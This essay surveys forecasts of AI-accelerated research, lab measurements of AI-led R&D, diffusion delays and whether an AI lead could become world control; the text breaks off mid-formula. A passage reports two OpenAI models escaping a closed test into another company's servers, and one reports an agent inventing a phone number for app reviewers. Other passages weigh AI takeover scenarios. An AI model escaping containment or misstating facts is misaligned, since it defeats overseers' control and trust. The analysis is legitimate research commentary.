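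Nobody knows how far software is from its limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden assume that software could still improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, or between a million and ten quadrillion times. Near the lower end, the explosion would stop after about 20 doublings.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, which is one of the strongest claims about invention in general. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply is growing about 25-fold a year, as companies buy more chips and use them more efficiently, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI matched human researchers, its contribution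 would soon far exceed theirs. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could be enough to produce the century of progress even without a software explosion, because the growth in effort would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

To illustrate such a pace, they imagine the discoveries and crises of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The United States would then have been the only country with the atomic bomb for about five months instead of four years.

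Their argument is strongest for fields where a shortage of good thinking limits progress. The 25-fold figure describes only the supply of thinking. A thousand times as many chemists would not make a thousand times as many discoveries if they had to share the same laboratories.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He estimated that a large part of the progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, and some could have come decades earlier. He took this as a sign that talent is scarce and that more of it would lead to earlier discoveries.

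He also listed five things that would limit even a very intelligent system:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- missing data, which more thinking cannot always replace
- problems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- human constraints, including laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits
- the laws of physics

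Amodei expected AI to find ways around some of these limits in time, for example by designing better experiments, but not around all of them, so he predicted that biology would go about ten times as fast rather than a hundred. His forecast is more useful than most because it names a field and a period, though the period begins only when AI of the kind he describes exists. The discoveries he mentions support the forecast less than they seem to. In hindsight, someone could clearly have discovered CRISPR earlier, but a scientist at the time would have had to pick it out from thousands of ideas that led nowhere.

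### What the AI companies have measured

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of task types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means AI did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

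The rise within six months is striking, but Anthropic used its own model to judge its own model's work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. The percentage also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and still wait just as long for its next training run to finish.

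OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI believes the agents are speeding up research, but warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with these measurements.

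*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on its newest model, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. The company's internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment.

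On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called AI's help in improving AI a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they came out. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November, but these were versions of one model with different balances of speed and depth, which is weaker evidence of acceleration than four new generations would be. His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, since AI can help a great deal with each model while the overall trend stays the same. It may describe a real change since October, but he gave no measurement that would show it.

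An outside index shows a similar trend to Google's. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best models' scores have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. In an intelligence explosion that rate should increase, but it has stayed constant. Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI's contribution is not yet enough to set off an explosion, though they think the newest systems are probably getting close.

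### METR's trials of developer speed

Company figures lack a comparison with the same work done without AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, made that comparison in a randomised trial in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports a 20% slowdown with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

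METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but announced the following February that the data were unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who would have gained most were probably the most likely to stay away, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

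METR still thought it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Some people nonetheless shared the update as proof of an 18% productivity gain, a misreading that Bowley (2026) corrects in *METR's developer productivity research*. The 2025 slowdown is now a poor guide to what AI can do, but it remains a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

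### Why lines of code are a poor measure

Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per person each day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. According to Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake*, the company conceded that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code might mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula implies that each becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which may be wrong because AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Developers may also ask AI for programs that nobody would have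 bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's best guess, after allowing for such effects, was that AI coding agents made the researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Overall progress would rise by less than researchers' productivity because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula in which researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, which is consistent with that formula.

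It is very uncertain how much a gain in people's productivity speeds up overall progress. By Kwa's formula, progress would double in speed if AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5. Anthropic had suggested that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40 if its staff really were four times as productive. The same measured gain could therefore mean that research was about to double in speed or was far from it.

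### Mathematics, where no laboratory is needed

If AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, it would show what AI can contribute to research that requires almost nothing but thinking. The problem calls for new ideas, and no telescope or clinical trial would help. Such a proof would be strong evidence against the view that AI can speed up only the routine parts of research.

Mathematics also suits the way developers now train AI. They can have a model attempt a problem many times, check which attempts succeed and train it on the results, all without waiting for real-world experiments. A biologist may have to wait months to learn whether an idea was right, and the answer may still be unclear.

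AI research falls between mathematics and biology. Researchers can test many ideas on a computer within hours, but the most important tests may need a training run lasting months. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. This is much weaker evidence of research ability than the Riemann proof, because workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. But it comes from the field that matters for the feedback loop.

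Even a great proof provides little evidence about r. To estimate r from mathematics, one would need to know how much more effort the next problem of similar importance took, and whether solving the previous problem had made AI any better at mathematics.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people should not expect AI to become far more intelligent than any human through accelerating self-improvement. He thinks such an extraordinary prediction needs much better evidence than its defenders have given. He also thinks Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers assume most of what they need to prove when they reason that a more intelligent system will be correspondingly better at increasing intelligence.

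One of Thorstad's main objections is that good ideas become harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase is a little over four doublings of effort, and in the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, so r can be above 1 even when ideas become much harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the same may be true of AI software. But chip makers also had growing equipment budgets, so their record doesn't show what researchers could do with a fixed supply of computers.

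Thorstad also points out that computing power has grown exponentially while performance in areas such as chess and weather forecasting has improved only linearly. Intelligence might likewise rise slowly even if the underlying hardware and software improved quickly. Ord shows that such comparisons depend on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, and linear growth in rating points is exponential growth in those odds. This weakens Thorstad's objection but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows which scale best reflects an AI system's ability to do research. The dependence on scale also weakens any argument for or against acceleration that relies on the shape of a trend line, including the straight line in Epoch AI's index.

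The other objections, that some step will hold back the rest and that physics sets limits, are hard to deny over the long run. They count most against growth that continues until machines are thousands of times as intelligent as people. Even if Thorstad is right about the singularity hypothesis, AI research could still go ten times as fast for three years before slowing down, which would produce as much progress as 30 years at today's pace.

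## What could keep great ability from having great effects

Even if AI research went ten times as fast, the results would change most people's lives only after someone turned them into products and others reorganised their work to use them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that this will take decades. They compare AI with electricity, which is also "normal" in their sense, and expect its effects to be profound but slow.

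### From invention to diffusion

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention produces new methods and abilities, and innovation turns them into products. Diffusion consists of early adoption, in which individuals learn to use the products, and adaptation, in which organisations and laws change to suit them. In a World Bank talk with the same title, Narayanan took his examples from programming. The language model is the invention, a code editor built on it is the product, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps.

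Each stage has its own speed limit. Suppose a hospital buys a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital has to test the system on its own patients, connect it to its records, train the nurses and decide who is to blame if the system misses a case. According to Prospect, Kapoor and Narayanan found that such systems often fail in real hospitals. A better model would fail less often, but the hospital would still have to decide who is to blame when it did.

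AI also enters workplaces that already use a lot of technology, so it often speeds up steps that were not holding the work back. This is the weak-links problem on the scale of a single office. In competitive fields, the gains may cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many documents, the judge has more to read and neither side is better off.

None of this requires AI to stop improving. In September 2025 the two men wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that readers should not accept their view because a new model disappoints or reject it because of a breakthrough. This makes the thesis harder to refute, although they do make a near-term prediction. They expect the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

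### Electricity in the factory

The best-known precedent for a long delay is the electrification of American factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s.

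In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left the shafts in place, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new building and a new way of running the factory, and few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still made money.

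Many companies now treat AI the way those owners first treated the electric motor. Fortune (2025) reports that AI projects often stall because managers add AI to existing routines without changing how the company makes decisions or who is responsible for mistakes. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the investment firm Citadel Securities as saying that AI may speed up its own improvement without speeding up its adoption.

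The comparison with electricity has limits. Electricity needed wires, motors and buildings, whereas anyone with a phone can use a new AI model on the day it comes out. An AI agent might also be able to plan the new routine, rewrite the old software and train the staff, while an electric motor could not redesign the factory.

In an experiment that Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 colleagues published in April 2026, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, but it could not speed up Apple's review. Besides writing the code, the agent put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and took the app through review. It made two errors along the way. One needed human help, and in the other the agent invented a phone number for the reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent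 checking whether Apple had made a decision.

New firms could shorten the delay. An old accounting firm might need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a new one could use it from the start and take the old firm's customers. A new manufacturer in 1900 still had to put up a factory, while a new accounting firm needs little more than computers and a licence. If this is right, adoption should be fastest in work that people already do on computers and slowest in work that depends on buildings, machinery or official permission.

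### The dispute over the speed of adoption

People disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. Those who think it is spreading faster than any earlier technology often mention that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that diffusion depends on how much people use a technology and for what, not just on whether they have access to it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which Narayanan cited in his talk, estimated that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5%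 to 3.5% of all working hours.

These figures are from before the agents of 2026, and the first may be weaker evidence than it looks. Use of the reasoning models rose sharply once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right model for the user. The main obstacle had been finding these models in a menu, rather than seeing the value of reasoning. Adoption can jump when a product handles a step that users would otherwise have to learn. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, also disputes the pair's measures of adoption and argues that a change could come slowly and still be unlike anything earlier technologies brought.

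Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of AI adoption as one of three main disputes in AGI forecasting, alongside how far current methods can go and how suddenly AI's abilities will rise. In a survey of AI researchers they cite, the median forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two rounds. The date for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to use the machines, moved 48 years earlier, so the gap shrank from 104 years to 69. The wording of the questions explains part of the gap, but the researchers seem to expect a long delay between ability and use, though a shorter one than before.

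### How the thesis has fared in 2026

The economic part of the thesis has held up well so far. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted that the American economy still looks as it would with a normal technology. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But the first years of a much faster change might look the same, if Erdil and Besiroglu are right that the largest gains come when AI takes over the last few tasks.

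Other parts of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument look less secure. They wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly improves AI. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research. That falls well short of an intelligence explosion, but "nowhere close" no longer seems a safe description. Kapoor and Narayanan think recursive self-improvement would still leave the outside obstacles in place, though they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong and is more likely to be wrong if AI reaches that point.

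They also wrote that keeping AI under control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test and got into another company's servers, which is evidence against that claim. OpenAI had lowered some of the models' safety limits for the test, so the case doesn't show how often ordinary products would do the same, but control ought to be easiest in a test environment.

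Slow adoption offers the least protection against deliberate harm. A hospital needs committees and training before it can use AI safely, but a thief who uses AI to break into the hospital's computers needs neither. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and their case against catastrophe depends on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and that defenders put them to good use. But they expect schools, hospitals and power grids, which often lack security staff, to be at real risk.

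### Intelligence and power

Some critics doubt that intelligence gives its owner much power. People who expect superintelligence to dominate the world often point to humanity's power over other animals. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds the comparison between humans and chimpanzees fairly compelling, but warns that it is a sample of one.

In *Better without AI*, David Chapman argues that even this one case has been misread. For hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that gave people great power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture changed rather than the brain. The industrial revolution almost certainly didn't happen because people had become innately smarter.

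*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares two people to show that power depends on more than individual intelligence. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water. Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. He owes this power to other people's discoveries and to the banks, shops and networks that let millions of strangers cooperate. Someone twice as clever as Bob would have more money to spend on the same things, but not technology twice as good.

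Grace therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. She makes an exception for problems that depend on the best single mind. An AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could solve a problem that no human can, and so surpass all of humanity at that task. The Riemann proof may be such a case, which is one reason not to infer from it that AI could out-produce an industry.

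Power also depends on what others allow. An AI system cannot vote or own a house, and the money it earns goes to its owner. Grace sees this as a serious handicap for AI systems that try to gain power for themselves. It doesn't hinder an owner who wants power, since the owner keeps the earnings and already has legal rights.

The natural reply is that AI would be a large population rather than a lone genius. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, but a company can start another copy of a trained model in minutes. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's computers could do the work of millions of researchers, which would make AI more like a country than like Alice. Such a population could share discoveries immediately and might go through centuries of cultural accumulation in a few years. Grace herself guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing knowledge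 and coordinating, and she agrees that enough AI labour could probably take over the world.

This reply largely answers Chapman if the knowledge can come from thinking and reading, but it is less convincing for knowledge that people gained by planting seeds, smelting ore and seeing what happened. A million copies of an AI can discuss a new alloy overnight, but someone or something still has to melt the metal to test it. Some knowledge has also never been written down, such as how an experienced worker can tell from a machine's sound that it is about to fail.

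### Planning in a chaotic world

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI would change the world but not take it over by out-planning everyone. They expected AI to surpass people at tasks with short time horizons and clear feedback. They thought the world is too unpredictable over longer periods for extra intelligence to bring much advantage. They also thought people using short-term AI tools could keep up with an AI that had long-term goals of its own.

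Chaos limits planning because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by about 20 days, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Measuring them a million times more accurately would extend it by only about 40 days. Grace expects a similar limit for real weather, and doubts AI could predict it much further ahead than people can.

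It is unclear whether politics resembles the weather in this way. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because these teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can know. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote a forecast of much faster change called *AI 2027*, objects that human brains evolved on the savanna, where nothing pushed them towards the best possible forecasts. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that people's abilities come from their tools and training as well as their brains. A long series of forecasts by AI and trained teams on the same questions could settle this better than arguing about evolution.

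Even if Barak and Edelman are right about planning, a conqueror may not need to see far ahead. Cortés could not have predicted the smallpox epidemic or the uprising in Tenochtitlan, and he succeeded by adapting to each. An AI system that noticed changes within minutes and revised its plans before its opponents had organized a response could win without a long-term plan. The limits of prediction are a good reason to doubt that a secret scheme could work perfectly for ten years, but they are much weaker evidence that a faster opponent would fail.

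### Delays that no one can think away

Some delays come from nature and others from rules or habits, and many steps involve both.

| Step | What takes physical time | What rules and habits add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a drug for a slow disease | Patients may take years to get better or worse | Separate trial phases, slow recruitment and official review |
| Breeding a new crop | Plants need a season to grow | Approval, and farmers' caution about untried seed |
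| Building a power station | Workers have to make, move and install heavy parts | Permits, lawsuits and queues for a connection to the grid |
| Reorganising an office | Very little | Contracts, retraining and fear of blame |

The first COVID-19 vaccines show how much delay people can remove when they want to. New vaccines had usually taken around ten years. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Governments paid for production before the trial results were in, and researchers overlapped stages they normally run one after another. But the main trial had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease. Almost all the time went on testing and production, so faster thinking could have saved at most a few days on the design.

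Construction times also vary more than physics requires. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, a Japanese reactor built in the 1990s, took about four years from first concrete to commercial operation. Vogtle 3, a reactor of similar size in the US state of Georgia, took ten. The extra six years came from problems such as redesigns, inexperienced suppliers and rework. AI might help with some of these, and robots might shorten the four years, but concrete would still need time to harden.

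Delays caused by people can last just as long. Kapoor and Narayanan mention American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. AI could design a replacement, but someone has to pay for it and accept the risk of switching over. Some delays also serve a purpose. A government that stopped requiring drug trials would get new drugs sooner, including dangerous ones. Governments might quickly drop such rules in a war or an economic race, so a forecast that relies on the rules also has to predict whether governments will keep them.

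### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from 2025 that tested whether AI's knowledge turns into practical ability. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks like those researchers do when working with viruses. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

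This is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, although similar models did very well on written biology tests. It does not rule out that they gave some help. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

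The result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable, or about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. A later model might guide beginners better, for instance by spotting a mistake in a photograph of their work, but it could not supply the materials or practise the movements for them. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to use these obstacles to prevent biological attacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A new trial with current models would show whether practical skill is still much of an obstacle.

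### Resistance

People may also resist the change. In some scenarios of gradual disempowerment, AI systems take over work, culture and government step by step until people permanently lose their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios treat people as onlookers, because they include many feedback loops that make matters worse but hardly any in which people notice what is happening and fight back.

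Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects countries to move at different speeds, because laws and institutions differ so much between the European Union, China and the United States.

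The record of such resistance is mixed. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Britain industrialised anyway. The screenwriters did better, winning limits on how studios could use AI, but they had a union and their employers could not easily replace them. Workers lose that leverage once AI can do their jobs. One of the scenarios he criticises assumes that AI-assisted security forces could hold down a revolt. He is right that this assumption needed a defence, but it is not absurd, since past rulers often fell when their soldiers refused to shoot, and AI might make such refusals matter less.

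Resistance would not necessarily reduce AI's effects. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people who depend on AI for their living opposing a bloc of people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by people expecting AI to transform the world, whether or not it is about to. A country could therefore suffer strikes, sabotage or even civil conflict over AI before most of its firms had learned to use it.

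## How to judge whether a lead in AI could become control of the world

A country whose AI was held back by strikes, laws or plain slowness might fall behind one without those delays. How much that would matter depends on how much power a lead in AI gives. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Much thinking about AI policy assumes that a big enough lead in AI would give its holder such an advantage, according to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*.

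Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage covers only what the holder could do. The United States may have had such an advantage during its nuclear monopoly, and if so, it did not use that advantage to dominate the world. Anyone arguing that a lead in AI will become control of the world therefore has to show that the leader could dominate everyone else and would try to.

A leader in AI could gain control of the world through military superiority, if its forces could defeat or intimidate every other power. It could also do so through economic growth, without threatening anyone, if its economy grew until all the others combined were too small to matter.

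### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines the economic route. He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

His argument uses the formula for accelerating growth, in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if the growth rate rises with output, the larger economy grows faster, and its share of their combined output keeps rising.

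Suppose two economies produce 60 and 40, and neither trades with the other or copies its inventions. If the constant k in the formula is 0.001, they grow as follows:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 86% |
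| 16.5 | 6,000 | 600% | 118 | 12% | 98% |

The smaller economy never shrinks, and after 16.5 years it produces almost three times as much as at the start. Its people could therefore be far richer than before, even if their country no longer had any influence. But most of the shift happens in the last few years, when the formula is least believable. If growth stopped accelerating after ten years, the larger economy's share would have risen by only nine percentage points.

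One of the four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade. If the two economies in the example traded freely, they would grow like a single economy of 100, at 10% a year at first, and the larger one would keep its 60% share. To pull ahead, it would have to stop trading and accept growth of 6%. A country with less than half of world output could not pull ahead this way, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about 25% of world output. In the same model, if it stood alone against a bloc with the other 75%, its share would fall to 10% within ten years.

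Davidson replies that a lead in AI could first lift the United States above half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he reckons a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. This works if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 25:75 to 200:75. But Britain started from a very small share and still produced only about 9% of the world's output in 1870, by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates. No country in modern times has gone from a quarter to two-thirds. Davidson's other reply, that the United States and its allies could form such a bloc without any of them growing first, is stronger because together they already produce more than half.

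Countries also depend heavily on one another. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Davidson answers that a leader with more than half of world output could withstand losing that trade. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what was left. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that let it pull ahead. Davidson assumes here that all countries would suffer about equally. A country that lost access to new chips might suffer more than most, since its growth would depend on running more AI.

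Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle. A leader has to invent each new technology, while the countries behind it can imitate, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. He points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, was enough to make such models easier to reproduce.

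To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its companies from selling many of their best products abroad. The companies would lose a lot of money, because AI is worth most when it works with people, machines and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. American companies might earn a large share of the profits, but the robots and the factories for making more of them would be in Germany.

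The last objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to begin. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop them. Allies with a shared ideology might trust one another not to split again, and a single country's government can keep its regions from breaking away.

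He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their present limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also do it, since it could use obedient AI systems to run the government and block any trade it disliked.

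### How fast could rivals copy?

In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that a leader would hardly need to block copying. People take months or years to buy a new product, take it apart and work out how to make it. If AI made one country's technology advance a hundred times as fast as normal, engineers elsewhere would still need that long, and the product would be obsolete by the time they finished. Spying would also get harder, because few people would know the secrets once AI systems did the research. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress in weapons. Kokotajlo thought that even a small country could outgrow the world with a large enough head start, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

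Davidson replied that the followers would have AI as well. If AI speeds up inventing a hundredfold, it should speed up copying at least as much, because copiers start with a working example. Kokotajlo agreed, but only for followers whose AI was about as good as the leader's, and he did not expect the followers to have such AI in time.

By the end of the exchange, Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how quickly factories could multiply. Davidson thinks the software explosion will eventually run out, and that the followers will then obtain AI almost as good as the leader's. If building a robot economy takes many years after that, they have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects factories to multiply so quickly that the leader will own more than half of the world's useful machinery before then. Davidson accepted that the leader would win in that case, but found it hard to know whether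 machinery could double in less than three months so soon after the software explosion. He also pointed out that firms such as ASML could demand a lot for their cooperation, or wait six months and deal with a rival.

Kokotajlo's scenario assumes that an industry can double its machinery every few months, which nobody has seen happen. He calls his own picture of it "extremely unconfident". The fast version can matter even if it is unlikely. He gave a probability between 5% and 50% to an even more extreme case, in which superintelligent AI designs and builds self-copying microscopic machines within three months. Davidson agreed that this case deserved more than 5%.

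Gaps between countries can also widen without secrecy. A country that follows ten years behind an economy growing at 2% a year is 18% poorer than it would be without the delay. If the leading economy grows at 18% a year, the same delay leaves the follower about 80% poorer. In the central scenario of a 2026 growth model, the leading economies automate nearly all work over 15 years and end up growing at 18% a year. Developing countries other than China follow the same path ten years later, and after 25 years their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

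The delay comes partly from wages. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. An employer in Seattle who replaces a worker costing $65,000 saves $15,000 a year. An employer in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker might cost $2,000, would lose $48,000. Higher interest rates and less reliable electricity in poor countries add to the delay. The model's growth rate and delay are guesses, however, and it counts China among the leading economies. It shows how AI could leave most of humanity far behind a few rich countries without putting any one of them in charge.

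In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that a country's rise often depends more on spreading general technologies through its whole economy than on inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the strongest economy, largely because it trained many ordinary engineers and used machine tools in one industry after another.

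If Ding is right, having the best model is a poor measure of national power, and a country that uses slightly worse AI in every factory and office could overtake the country that invented the technology. His cases took place over decades, so they do not refute Kokotajlo, who thinks the contest could end within a year or two. But they suggest that anyone who expects this contest to be so much shorter than the earlier ones bears the burden of proof.

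### Would nuclear deterrence still hold?

Even a country that produced nearly everything might be unable to give orders to a much poorer country that had nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson conceded that his post had overlooked this. Another reader answered that such a wealthy country would eventually have the technology to take away its rivals' ability to retaliate.

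Nuclear deterrence depends on that ability, known as a second-strike capability. A state has one if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unbearable damage to the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a first strike would be worth the risk:

V* = (I + (1 - π)D) / π

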